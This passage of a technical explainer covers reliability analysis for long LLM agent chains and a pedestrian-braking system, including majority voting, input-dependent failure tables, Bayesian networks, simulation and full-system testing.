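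Suppose the model is wrong 60% of the time on ten of the million steps. Its average error rate is still 5.00%, but with a required lead of six, the wrong answer wins each of those ten votes 92% of the time, and the task has practically no chance of success. An engineer therefore needs to look for steps on which the model is wrong more often than right, which the average error rate doesn't reveal. Running each step in a sample many times would reveal any such steps in it, but if only one step in 100,000 is wrong that often, the sample needs about 300,000 different steps to have a 95% chance of including one.

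The voter also limits the chain. If it fails once in 100,000 steps, a chain of a million steps has about a 0.005% chance of succeeding, however good the samples are.

Patel and colleagues report that their system made errors 14,700 times less often than a single agent. That figure is the ratio of a 5% error rate to their target of 3.4 errors per million. Confirming the target rate at 95% confidence would take about 880,000 independent steps without an error.

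### Limits that depend on the input

When components affect each other, an engineer can still analyse the system by measuring each component's failure probability for each kind of input it may get. Suppose the detector's output falls into three groups at a given noise level, and the tracker loses the pedestrian with a different probability in each.

| Detector's output | How often, old detector | How often, new detector | Tracker then loses the pedestrian |
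|---|---|---|---|
| Box within half a metre | 95% | 91.5% | 0.1% |
| Box off by half a metre to 1.5 metres | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| No box | 1% | 0.5% | 60% |

Multiplying across each row of the table and adding the products gives a system failure probability of 1.5% with the old detector and 2.0% with the new one. A fault tree that uses only the detector's miss rate and the tracker's failure probability on good boxes would give 1.1% and 0.6%, which would make the new detector look better. Choosing it on that basis would be a mistake, because the slightly misplaced boxes cause most of the failures. The table remains valid for a new detector only if its misplaced boxes resemble the old detector's, so the swap test is still necessary.

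A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many components, and it can represent a fault that only sometimes causes another, which the gates of a fault tree cannot. Portinale and Bobbio give the example of a power supply with three states instead of two. If the supply is dead, the processor that depends on it fails. If its voltage is too high, the processor fails with a probability of two thirds. If there are two supplies and both deliver too high a voltage, the probability rises to 89%.

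Portinale and Bobbio argue that minimal cut sets no longer make sense with such probabilities in the network, because no set of failures is certain to bring the system down. Instead, they list the state of every component in a complete description and rank these descriptions by how probable each is once the system has failed. For the braking system, the most probable description of a failure would be a misplaced box and a lost track, a combination that the fault tree doesn't contain.

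Bayesian networks can't represent loops, and a group of agents that answer each other's messages contains many. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. They may reinforce each other's errors until they agree on a wrong answer, or keep repeating the same conversation. The researchers recommend simulating such systems, then testing them in stages that gradually expose them to more serious consequences.

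A simulation of the braking system would sample a scene, add noise, pass the detector's actual output to the tracker and the tracker's to the planner, and count how often the car fails to brake. It needs no formula for how errors add, cancel or get masked, because it runs the components themselves. Its main weakness is that the simulated scenes may be unrealistic. For example, if the simulated noise shifts every box independently, a tracker that averages over frames will look better than it does on the road.

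The final figure therefore has to come from a test of the complete system on demands from its operational profile. As with a single component, 30,000 such demands without a failure are enough to support a limit of 0.0001, however the components affect each other. If the engineer replaces any component, even with a better one, the whole system needs a new test.
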